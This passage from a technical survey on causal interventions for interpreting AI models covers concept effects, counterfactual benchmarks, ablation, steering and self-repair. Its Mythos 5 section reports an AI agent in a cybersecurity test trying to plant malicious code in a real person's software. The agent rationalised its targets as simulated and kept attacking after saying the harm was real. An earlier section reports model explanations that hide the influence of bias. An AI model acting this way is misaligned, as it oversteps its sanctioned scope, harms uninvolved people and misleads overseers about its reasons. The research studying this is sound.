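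Suppose the rain program receives its two sensor readings in a written paragraph, and an editing model has to change X from 0 to 1. When X reads 0, W also reads 0 on 82% of nights. Because the editor has mostly seen sensors that agree, it also changes W to 1 in a tenth of the paragraphs where both read 0. The program's average output then rises by 0.08, so X appears to have an effect even though the program does not use X.

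### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, applied the average causal effect to concepts. They treat the concepts in a picture as causes of the image, and the image as the only route by which those concepts reach a classifier. For a concept C that is either present or absent, the causal concept effect is

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)],

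where I is the image and f(I) is the classifier's output. The means depend on the process that turns concepts into images. Pasting the same picture of a car into every street scene is a different process from the one that puts cars into real photographs, and the two can give different effects. A study therefore has to state how it makes the change as well as which concept it changes.

The definition assumes that one can change a concept without changing the others. This assumption fails when concepts exclude each other. For example, turning a daytime scene into a night scene also removes the daylight.

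Goyal and colleagues used pictures of a single coloured bar to show why the measure is useful. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones on pictures in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Switching a bar's colour did not change the network's answers, so the causal concept effect of colour was zero. TCAV, an explanation method that looks for concepts in a network's activations, still gave colour a score of 1.0, probably because colour and orientation were closely correlated.

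Flipping the colour of a bar is easy, but replacing a male doctor in a photograph with a woman in the same clothes and pose is much harder. For such cases, Goyal and colleagues trained a second network to generate images with a chosen concept. This network can make the same mistake as the editor in the rain example. If cars and bicycles usually appear together, it may add a car when generating an image with a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues expected their approach to reduce confounding but not eliminate it, and checked it on data for which they could calculate the true effect.

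### Edited texts as a test of explanations

Researchers can use pairs of texts that differ in one concept to test other explanation methods. They run the model on both texts, take the difference between its outputs as the concept's effect for that pair, and check how closely each method estimates that effect.

*CEBaB* (2022) introduced this kind of benchmark for restaurant reviews. People edited each review to change one of four concepts, and the models being explained predicted the review's sentiment. Many popular explanation methods poorly estimated how the concepts affected these predictions, and often did no better than a simple method that compared reviews with matching concepts.

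Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue in *LIBERTy* that this benchmark is now too limited because its reviews are short and the relationships between its concepts are simple. The edits also show how a person would rewrite a finished review, which may differ from how the review would have read if the concept had been different from the start.

Their replacement generates the texts from a known structural causal model:

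1. Draw values for at least eight concepts, such as a job applicant's gender, education and work experience, using equations in which some concepts influence others.
2. Choose an invented author and a text structure taken from real writing or interview questions.
3. Have GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, write the text with its random choice of words switched off.
4. Change one concept, recalculate the concepts it influences, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same author, structure and noise values.

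The benchmark has three sets of texts: interviews with nurses, used to predict workplace violence; medical forum posts, used to detect diseases; and personal statements, used to rate job applicants. The texts in each set average about 300 to 350 words. Together, the sets contain about 3,200 pairs of original and changed texts.

Toker and colleagues compared explanation methods on five language models, three of which they had trained on the benchmark's tasks. In the table, an error of 0 is perfect. The last column shows how often a method correctly identified which of two concept changes had the larger effect on a prediction. Guessing would score about 0.5.

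| Method | How it estimates a concept's effect | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, task-trained | Finds a similar text with the other concept value, using a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by concepts | Finds a text with similar predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by general similarity | Finds a text with a similar overall meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 |
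| Generated edits | Has a language model rewrite the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasure (disease texts only) | Removes the concept from the model's activations | 0.65 | 0.46 |

On the restaurant reviews, generated edits had done better than matching. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how each benchmark produced its changed texts. A language model can imitate a person editing a short review, so its edits come close to that benchmark's reference texts. In the new benchmark, the texts available for matching come from the same process as the reference texts. Each benchmark therefore favours the method most similar to the way it produced its changed texts, and neither ranking shows which method would work best on texts written by people.

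The best method also explained some models much better than others. Its error was 0.16 for DeBERTa, a small model trained on the task, and 0.48 for GPT-4o, which was not. The matching network had also been trained on the task, so it probably measured similarity in much the same way as DeBERTa did.

Errors of this size could mislead an auditor. The three concepts with the largest effects on GPT-4o's ratings of job applicants were work experience, education and race. The best method listed education, work experience and age, so an auditor relying on it would have overlooked race.

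Toker and colleagues also measured how sensitive each model was to a concept by adding up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the possible answers, which gives twice the total variation. Their results only partly support their conclusion that some language models, such as GPT-4o, respond very little to demographic concepts, possibly because developers trained them not to. Changing a nurse's race moved GPT-4o's predictions by 0.72, more than it moved the predictions of any of the other four models, and more than it moved the simulated outcome (0.48). Changing an applicant's gender moved GPT-4o's ratings by only 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the simulated outcome.

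These figures are also total effects. In the benchmark's equations, an applicant's gender influences education and work experience, so changing the gender in a text may also change the career it describes. The figures therefore do not show whether the model would rate the same career differently for a man and a woman.

### Comparing effects with a model's own explanations

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, tested a language model's explanations of its answers by comparing the concepts the explanations mention with the concepts that affect the answers. Unlike Toker and colleagues, they changed one concept and kept the rest of the question the same.

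In one example, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had to choose the better-qualified of two candidates for a nursing job. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man and candidate B a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials the model chose B 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose B only 30% of the time. Its explanations mentioned the candidates' traits or skills in more than 80% of cases and their ages in more than 60%, but never their gender.

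Matton and colleagues define a concept's effect on a question as the relative entropy from the model's answers to the changed question to its answers to the original, averaged over the possible changes. For the gender swap this is

0.70 × log₂(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × log₂(0.30/0.74) = 0.61 bits.

They then calculate how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered, averaged over the original and changed questions. The faithfulness of the explanations is the correlation between this frequency and the concept's measured effect, across all the concepts in the question. Suppose traits and age each had an effect of 0.1 bits, and the explanations mentioned traits 84% of the time, age 67% of the time and gender never. The correlation would be −0.98, because gender has by far the largest effect.

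A correlation compares patterns and ignores overall levels, so the score would be the same if the explanations mentioned every concept half as often. Because the correlation is also unstable for a question with only a few concepts, the researchers estimate the scores for a whole dataset together, assuming that concepts of the same kind, such as all those describing people's demographics, have effects of similar size. This needs fewer runs, but it could hide a single question in which a usually unimportant concept decides the answer.

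A second language model lists the concepts, rewrites the questions and judges which concepts each explanation treats as influential. If it changes anything besides the intended concept when rewriting a question, the measured effect will be wrong, and a faithful explanation may look unfaithful. This mistake is unlikely when the model swaps two candidates' genders, but more likely when it changes a patient's symptoms in a medical question.

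Matton and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions designed to reveal social bias, some explanations hid the influence of bias, and some from each of the three models hid the influence of safety measures. On medical questions, the explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer. Users therefore can't rely on asking a model to find out what it responded to.

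### Changing what an agent knows about its situation

An agent, which acts over many steps, may respond to its circumstances in ways that its past behavior doesn't reveal. Suppose a cleaning robot has only found dirt in rooms where the light was on. Its movements would look the same whether it was searching for dirt or heading for the light. Switching on the light in a clean room would distinguish the two.

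The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, ran a more serious experiment of this kind after an incident in July 2026. It had been testing Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on a cybersecurity challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into software maintained by a real person unconnected to the test. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

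During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. It may have attacked them because it took them to be simulated. If so, telling it that they were real should have stopped the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident without internet access, using another model to simulate the responses to the agent's actions. When an agent's record of a long task grows too large, the agent continues from a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack and removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then made as many as 16 further edits. In some, they stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person outside the scope of the test, and in one they stated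 that the attack would not help solve the challenge.

Each model had 225 replays, 25 at each of nine levels from no edits to all 16. Mythos 5's attack rate did not fall as the number of edits rose, and the model continued the attack in all 25 replays with all 16 edits. The edits therefore had no measurable average causal effect on whether it attacked.

The team next added a section that repeated that the people were real and out of scope, and told the model not to attack them. Mythos 5 still continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays, so the section had a large effect (−0.88) but did not stop the attack reliably. The samples are small, and a true attack rate of 89% with all 16 edits would still produce 25 attacks in 25 replays about 5% of the time. The true rate with the added section could plausibly be from 3% to 31%.

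### What the model said and what it did

At the same point, Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the model about its situation instead of letting it continue. The edits changed its answers but not its actions. After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

Five other models, three from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, also frequently continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm real people. A seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never continued it. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question. When asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, all from Anthropic, clearly attacked despite answering yes.

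Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for saying that the maintainer was simulated. When asked directly, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project in 90% of its answers, although many human programmers use such files. In 12% of its answers, it treated the year, 2026, as a sign of simulation, although the year was correct.

The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning" because every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They suggest that training may have favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they did not have enough information about training to test this. The one-sidedness is suggestive, but it may be partly an artefact, because the maintainer was real and readers are less likely to notice a bad argument for a true conclusion.

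Stronger evidence comes from asking Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every step of the 25 replays with all 16 edits. As the attack went on, its answers more often described the maintainer as simulated. New evidence doesn't seem to explain the change, because another model classified what Mythos 5 had observed as evidence against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18 replays, as no evidence either way in six, and as evidence for a link in one.

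This drift also limits what the main result can show. The edits set the summary's text, but the model could still reason its way to a different conclusion, much as a gene in a knockdown still responds to its usual causes. In the replays, telling Mythos 5 that the maintainer was real did not stop it, but this leaves open what it would have done if it had treated the maintainer as real throughout.

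The replays also can't separate the model's response to its target from a tendency to carry on with a plan. Every replay began with the attack under way, and the researchers counted preparing a harmful action as continuing. The section that reduced the attack rate combined a statement about the target with a direct order, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the reduction.

Finally, the replays were simulated, and a model that noticed this might have attacked because no real person was at risk. In just 9% of replays, Mythos 5 considered whether its tools' responses were simulated, so this probably doesn't explain its behaviour. However, a model's written reasoning may not include everything that influences it. The team left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the main analysis because that model suspected a simulation too often.

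### A hundred other scenarios

To find out whether the incident was a peculiarity of one situation, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the challenge. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the scope of the test:

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
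| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

A model can have a low attack rate for reasons other than avoiding harm. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles in their reasoning, so they might attack more often where attacking was easier. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Opus 4.8 also ran out of space for its record in 153 of its 200 runs, which may have cut some attacks short.

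The rates are also hard to compare because the models differed in how they interpreted the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real targets. The attacks still broke the task's rules.

For the newer Anthropic models, the likely error is in the opposite direction. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it would behave as intended) in only 2% of its runs on the challenges. The newer models raised it much more often, and models that suspect such a test generally don't attack. The newer models' lower attack rates could therefore come from better alignment, greater skill at recognising tests, or both. Comparing models can't settle this, because the newer ones differ in both respects. A more informative experiment would give the same model the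 same challenge with and without signs of an alignment test.

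## The effect of a network's internal activations on its output

Rewriting a prompt changes many of a language model's activations at once. To find out which of them affect the output, researchers can keep the prompt fixed and change specific activations while the model runs.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and a small network called an MLP processes each list separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model calculates a score called a logit for every possible next token. A token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

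### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers change activations in three main ways:

- **Ablation** replaces a part's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input, such as zero or an average.
- **Patching** copies in the activation that the same part had on another input.
- **Steering** adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activation, for example the average difference between activations on polite and rude texts.

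Ablation and patching can lead to opposite conclusions about the same part. Suppose a program stores the readings of the two rain sensors in separate memory cells and outputs 1 if either cell holds 1. When both cells hold 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output at 1, which suggests that neither matters. But when both hold 0, patching a 1 into either changes the output, which suggests that both matter. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a similar result for an idealised network and shows that neither measurement limits the other without further assumptions.

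### What to put in place of an activation

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for an activation, because nothing makes it neutral. Suppose the rain program stores sensor W's reading as 5 for dry and 7 for rain, then subtracts 5 and divides by 2 to get its output. The table shows how far each kind of ablation moves the output from its original value of 0 or 1.

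| Replacement for the stored value | Output | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2.5 | 9.25 |
| Mean (6) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Resampled from a random night (5 or 7) | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| Constant with the smallest error (6) | 0.5 | 0.25 |

All four replacements remove everything the cell held about W, so their results differ only because of the values they put in. Resampling resembles the cut used to measure arrow strength, which also feeds in an independent value.

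*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing an activation with the constant that harms the network's performance least. It attributes any extra harm under the other methods to replacement values that pass false information to later layers. In the example, the best constant is the mean, but in a strongly nonlinear network it may be another value, which the experimenter has to search for.

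The choice of replacement values matters even more when researchers test a circuit, a small set of parts that supposedly produces a behaviour, by keeping the circuit and replacing everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. The higher figure is misleading because many parts outside the circuit lower the predicted token's logit, so zeroing them all can raise that logit above its level in the intact model.

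Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They pair each true statement with a false version and record a neuron's activation on both. Replacing the activation with v then gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ,

where m is the midpoint of the two activations and Δ is the partner's activation minus the original one. A dose of 1 leaves the activation as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 puts in the partner's activation.

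For example, suppose the neuron's activation is 8 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Zero ablation gives the true statement a dose of 10/(−6) = −1.67, which goes beyond the false statement's activation, and gives the false statement a dose of +1.67, which exaggerates the original signal. It doesn't remove the signal in either case. Mean ablation is closer to neutral on average but can give a very large dose to pairs whose activations differ only slightly.

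### How large an effect has to be

In an ordinary network, nearly every unit has some effect on the units after it. Bleher (2026) notes in *The Tangled Web They Weave* that intervening on single neurons therefore reveals a causal link to everything downstream, which only reproduces the network's wiring diagram. Measuring how large an effect is tells us more than showing that it exists.

An early method selected units with a significance test. In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023) cut or weakened a unit's outgoing connections in image classifiers and selected the unit if this significantly (at the 5% level) lowered the average score of the class being explained. Passing this test shows that an effect is probably real, but with enough images even a tiny effect passes.

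A more demanding test compares the damage from an ablation with the damage from an equally large disturbance at the same place. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) does this for an image model, using disturbances unrelated to what the ablated block had computed. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for steering. Steering moved the models' behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.124 on the paper's scale. Three kinds of control directions had average effects close to zero, including some chosen to disrupt unrelated prompts as much as the steering direction did. The effect was therefore specific to the steering direction, although other directions might represent the same behaviour.

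### Self-repair

Removing an important part can also have a small effect because other parts make up for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows how common this is by comparing two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the experimenter ablates the layer and lets all later layers respond.

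McGrath and colleagues ablated layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, replacing each layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it.

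They found two reasons:

- When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.
- Late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the predicted token. After the ablation, they lowered it less.

These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logits. A layer that directly added 10 logits would therefore appear to add only about 3. At layer 23 of 32, the responses explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed the output, a figure that measures how predictable the compensation was, not how complete.

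Whether to use 10 or 3 depends on the question. Someone who plans to delete the layer needs the total effect, while someone explaining how the intact model reached its answer may prefer the direct effect. An automated search that ranks parts by total effect will tend to miss parts with good backups.

Researchers had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches units off, but this model's developers had not used dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might occasionally break parts of the network by accident and so reward robustness.

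*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair of single attention heads across ordinary training text. Part of the cause is normalization, a step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If removing a head shrinks the stream's overall size by 10%, normalization multiplies everything that remains by 1.11. Another part comes from a few neurons that usually oppose the removed head's output.

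### Backups and counterweights

The best-studied case is a task in which a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, three attention heads help produce the answer, "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the margin between the right and wrong names from 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' separate effects would suggest.

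As with the repetition code, testing one part at a time can miss the backups. Gong and colleagues prove that any score that tests each part only in the intact model can be the same for a fully dormant backup as for an irrelevant part. They instead ablate each candidate twice, once with the main heads working and once without them, and rank candidates by how much larger their effect is without the main heads.

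A ranking's score is the probability that it places a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing scores 0.5. The method scored 0.94, while the best ranking from the intact model scored 0.67. Removing other sets of three heads in place of the main ones lowered the score to 0.40, although the damage was similar. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general. The method can find the backups only if the researcher already knows the main heads.

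Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu dispute the idea that backup components switch on when another component is removed. Suppose one neuron adds 10 to the answer's logit and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of whatever the first one adds. Together they add 6. Removing the first neuron also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 6 instead of 10. This looks like 40% self-repair, but no other component has made up for the missing neuron.

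A gradual experiment can distinguish the two possibilities. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal has fallen far enough, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion throughout. The three researchers tested this in four language models that judged statements true or false. They varied the dose λ given to one or two neurons responsible for about half of the judgement, and fitted a straight line to each later part's contribution:

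E = own + γλ.

Here "own" is a constant for each part and type of statement, and γ measures how strongly the part responds to the dosed neurons. A negative γ means the part counteracts them. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each part's range.

This is good evidence that much apparent repair is the release of existing opposition. It doesn't establish the researchers' claim that self-repair has a single explanation. Of the 68 parts, 16 had positive slopes, which means they made the damage worse. The researchers also chose the 81 parts for promoting or suppressing words related to truth, and this selection may favour counterweights. In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were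 counterweights.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divide the repair into its sources:

harm = deficit − release − backup − normalization.

The deficit is the direct contribution of the removed heads, and the harm is the fall in the margin between the two names. Release is the reduction in opposition from heads known to suppress the predicted name, and backup is the net change in all other parts. When the researchers removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, the repair was 0.97 logits. Release supplied 0.32, backup supplied 0.51, and normalization accounted for the rest. These figures don't settle the dispute, because some of the backup could be reduced opposition from parts they had not classified as suppressors.

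Gupta and colleagues also show that the amount of repair depends on the model's size. They compared six models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same data, at the same deficit of 0.5 logits. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, recovered fully and finished 0.05 logits above its original margin. The largest, with 12 billion, still lost 0.38 logits. In the intact models, the known suppressors subtracted 1.1 logits in the smallest and only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest had less suppression to release. A second family of models showed the same trend. Researchers therefore cannot use the 70% figure from 2023 to correct ablation results from other models or tasks.

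### Activations outside the normal range

Overwriting an activation can put a network into a state that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose two activations, plotted as a point, always lie within a circle of radius r centred on the origin. One input gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Combining the first number from one with the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, 1.41r from the centre, even though each number is normal on its own. Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention shifted activations away from their usual distribution, and they note that some published experiments multiply activations by as much as 15.

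Such a departure is harmless if later layers ignore the direction in which the activation moved, but misleading if it activates a pathway that the model never normally uses. For example, suppose a program stores sensor W's reading in two cells, A and B. It outputs B if the cells agree, as they always do in normal use, and 1 as a warning if they disagree. On a dry night, patching a 1 into A changes the output to 1. This looks as though the program read rain from A, but the warning rule produced the output. Patching a 0 into A on a wet night would reveal the mistake, because the output would stay at 1.

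Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways like this in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' normal behaviour. Switching them off let Liu and Chen check which of 1.4 million interventions had depended on them.

In a task where the model chose "he" or "she", checking for edited activations far from their normal values did not identify the interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway. Two standard distance measures scored 0.21 to 0.46 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Those interventions were, if anything, closer to normal than the ones that succeeded in the usual way.

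Liu and Chen's own test forces every unit in later layers back into the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of range, the case it is designed to detect. When each unit stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version helped only in some cases.

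Tests on models with planted pathways show what can go wrong, but they don't measure how often it does. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range units. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one grammar task, but only when the researchers deliberately prevented the search from using the model's usual representation of the answer. Interventions found by search deserve particular suspicion. Liu and Chen ran a common method, which searches for the direction with the desired effect, on models with planted pathways that pushed units out of range. On the "he" or "she" task, 81% to 100% of the method's successes came through those pathways.

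Steering often requires unusually large changes. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a steering vector with the change that naturally occurs in one layer when a model does the target task. Copying in the natural activation at that layer had almost no effect, and the same was true of the steering vector at its natural size. Only the much larger vector that researchers conventionally use changed the answers. Strong steering shows what someone could make the model do, which may be very different from what normally moves its output, much as capacity differs from information flow.

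Researchers have tried to keep interventions closer to the model's normal states. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trained a second model on ordinary activations and used it to adjust steered ones. This produced more fluent text at the same strength of concept. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested steering on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along the curved surface where the activations lie produced outputs closer to the model's natural ones than steering in a straight line did.

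Bleher goes further by changing the input so that the chosen neurons gradually become less active, rather than overwriting any activations. This guarantees that the network could reach every state the method produces. But changing the input also changes other neurons directly, which brings back confounding. His results include links from later neurons to earlier ones, which cannot be causal effects in a network without loops. Untrained networks also gave structures about as large as those from trained ones, so a large structure is not evidence that the network learned it.

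### Choosing features by their ordinary activity

Researchers often choose which activations to change by finding those that accompany a behaviour. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of thousands. They rank the features by how closely their activity correlates with the behaviour, then steer or ablate the top ones.

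Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, ask whether such rankings can reveal the effects of the interventions. Their estimand, the intervention attribution, is

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)].

H is the model's list of activations, and Δ(H) is the experimenter's change to them. F(H) is the output, here the log-probability of the correct answer on a standardised scale. The gradient, ∇F(H), lists the slope of the output with respect to each activation. The dot product ∇F(H) · Δ(H) predicts the change in output by multiplying each activation's change by its slope and adding the products, and E averages over prompts. If two activations change by 0.1 and −0.2 and their slopes are 3 and 1, the predicted change in output is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

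This first-order effect is a linear approximation of how the output changes near the current activations. One backward pass through the network gives all the slopes for a prompt. The formula covers both steering, where Δ is the same for every prompt, and ablation, where Δ depends on how active the feature was.

Guo and colleagues prove that records of activations and outputs generally don't determine α. For example, suppose two activations, h₁ and h₂, are equal on every prompt and the output is h₂. For any number c, the formula h₂ + c(h₁ − h₂) would produce the same records. But raising h₁ by 1 while holding h₂ fixed changes the output by c under this formula and has no effect under the original. Since c could be anything, the records don't even determine the sign of the effect. Correlations, rank tests and differences between averages depend only on the records, so they can't determine it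 either.

The general proof works the same way. It applies whenever the average edit points at least partly in a direction in which the recorded activations never vary, unless the researcher can rule out some of the possible formulas. In the experiments, nearly all of a typical steering edit pointed in such directions, partly because the researchers split the prompts into groups of at most 11, whose activations can vary in at most ten directions out of thousands. With more prompts, the activations would vary in more directions, and the proof doesn't apply to an edit that lies entirely within those directions.

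### Where the gap comes from

A common way to turn ordinary activity into a prediction is a linear probe, which fits a straight line from a feature's activity to the output. Multiplying the line's slope by the size of the edit gives a predicted change, ρ. Guo and colleagues prove that its error splits exactly into three terms:

ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance.

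**The Stein residual** arises when the output is a nonlinear function of an activation h. Suppose the output is h³ and h is −1, 0 or 1 equally often. The best-fitting straight line has a slope of 1, but the curve's own slope, 3h², averages 2. For an edit that raises h by 1, these slopes give ρ = 1 and α = 2, so the residual ρ − α is −1.

**The omitted-variable term** arises when other activations are correlated with the one that the probe reads. In the example with two equal activations, a probe on h₁ has a slope ρ of 1 because h₁ always matches h₂, which determines the output. Editing h₁ alone doesn't change the output, so α is 0 and this term accounts for the whole difference between ρ and α. The term also covers edits to tokens that the probe does not read.

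**The edit–gradient covariance** arises when the edit is largest on the prompts where the output is most sensitive to it. Suppose a feature is active on 1 prompt in 100, with a value of 5, and the output's slope with respect to the feature is 1 on that prompt and 0 on the others. Ablating the feature lowers the output by an average of 0.05. Multiplying the average edit by the average slope gives 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, which misses 99% of the effect. The covariance is zero for steering, because the edit is the same on every prompt.

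### Predictions against real interventions

Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction on GPT-2, two of Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1, using 11 tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. The table shows how often each kind of prediction had the same sign as the real effect of ablating one feature, and how strongly the gradient's predictions correlated with the real effects.

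| Model | Attribution as a share of the probe's slope (median) | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Correlation, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 0.97 |

The gradient is clearly better, but the probe's low scores exaggerate the difference. A random guess at the sign would be right half the time, and the probe does worse because it reads only the last token. It predicts no change for a feature that is inactive there, and the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong. They also tried probes that averaged over all the tokens. These rarely predicted zero, but they still disagreed with the attribution's sign in 16% to 54% of cases and greatly overstated its size.

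The gradient is reliable only for moderate changes. For small steering steps, the attribution matched the real effect almost exactly. It still had the right sign in nearly all cases when the step was as large as the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that size, the error was more than half the predicted value for most features. The large vectors that researchers often use for steering may therefore be too large for the gradient to predict their effects reliably, so those effects have to be tested directly.

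One example shows how a ranking can mislead. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method that allows for dependence between features had selected 39 of them for this kind of question.

| Ablated feature | Rank by ordinary activity | Size of the edit | Probability of "Turkish" | Predicted change | Real change |
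|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102779 | 1st | 97 | 0.353 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| 99439 | 23rd | 24 | 0.403 | 0.224 | 0.201 |

The last two columns are in standardised units of log-probability. Ablating the top-ranked feature changed the activations four times as much as ablating the lower-ranked one, but had less than a tenth of the effect on the output. Removing the lower-ranked feature made "Turkish" more likely, so that feature had been suppressing the answer. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required gradient-based selection to do better, so the example illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

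A fairer test compares selection methods on prompts that were not used to make the selection. Guo and colleagues chose up to ten features per task by each method and ablated them together. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the features chosen by attribution had a larger effect than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or the probe's slope. They also had a larger effect than those chosen by the method from the Turkish example in 23 of the 28, but that advantage could be due to the choice of tasks. Researchers do not always want a larger effect on the answer's probability, since the best feature for correcting a fault may be one that changes little else.

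### Error guarantees for intervention tests

All these effects are averages over a sample of prompts and interventions. Researchers tend to check results as they come in, stop when the numbers look good, and concentrate on promising cases. These habits can make an ordinary margin of error too small. Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity is a set of statistical methods that account for them.

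The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers and chooses a score between 0 and 1. For patching, the score can be the share of the model's normal behaviour that the patch restores:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

"Clean" is the output on the original prompt, "corrupted" is the output on an altered prompt, and "patched" is the output on the altered prompt when the experimenter replaces some activations with those from the clean run. The score is (patched − corrupted)/(clean − corrupted). If the clean, corrupted and patched outputs are 3, −3 and 2.4, the score is 5.4/6 = 0.9. Scores above 1 count as 1, so a patch that overshoots the clean output gets the same score as one that matches it exactly.

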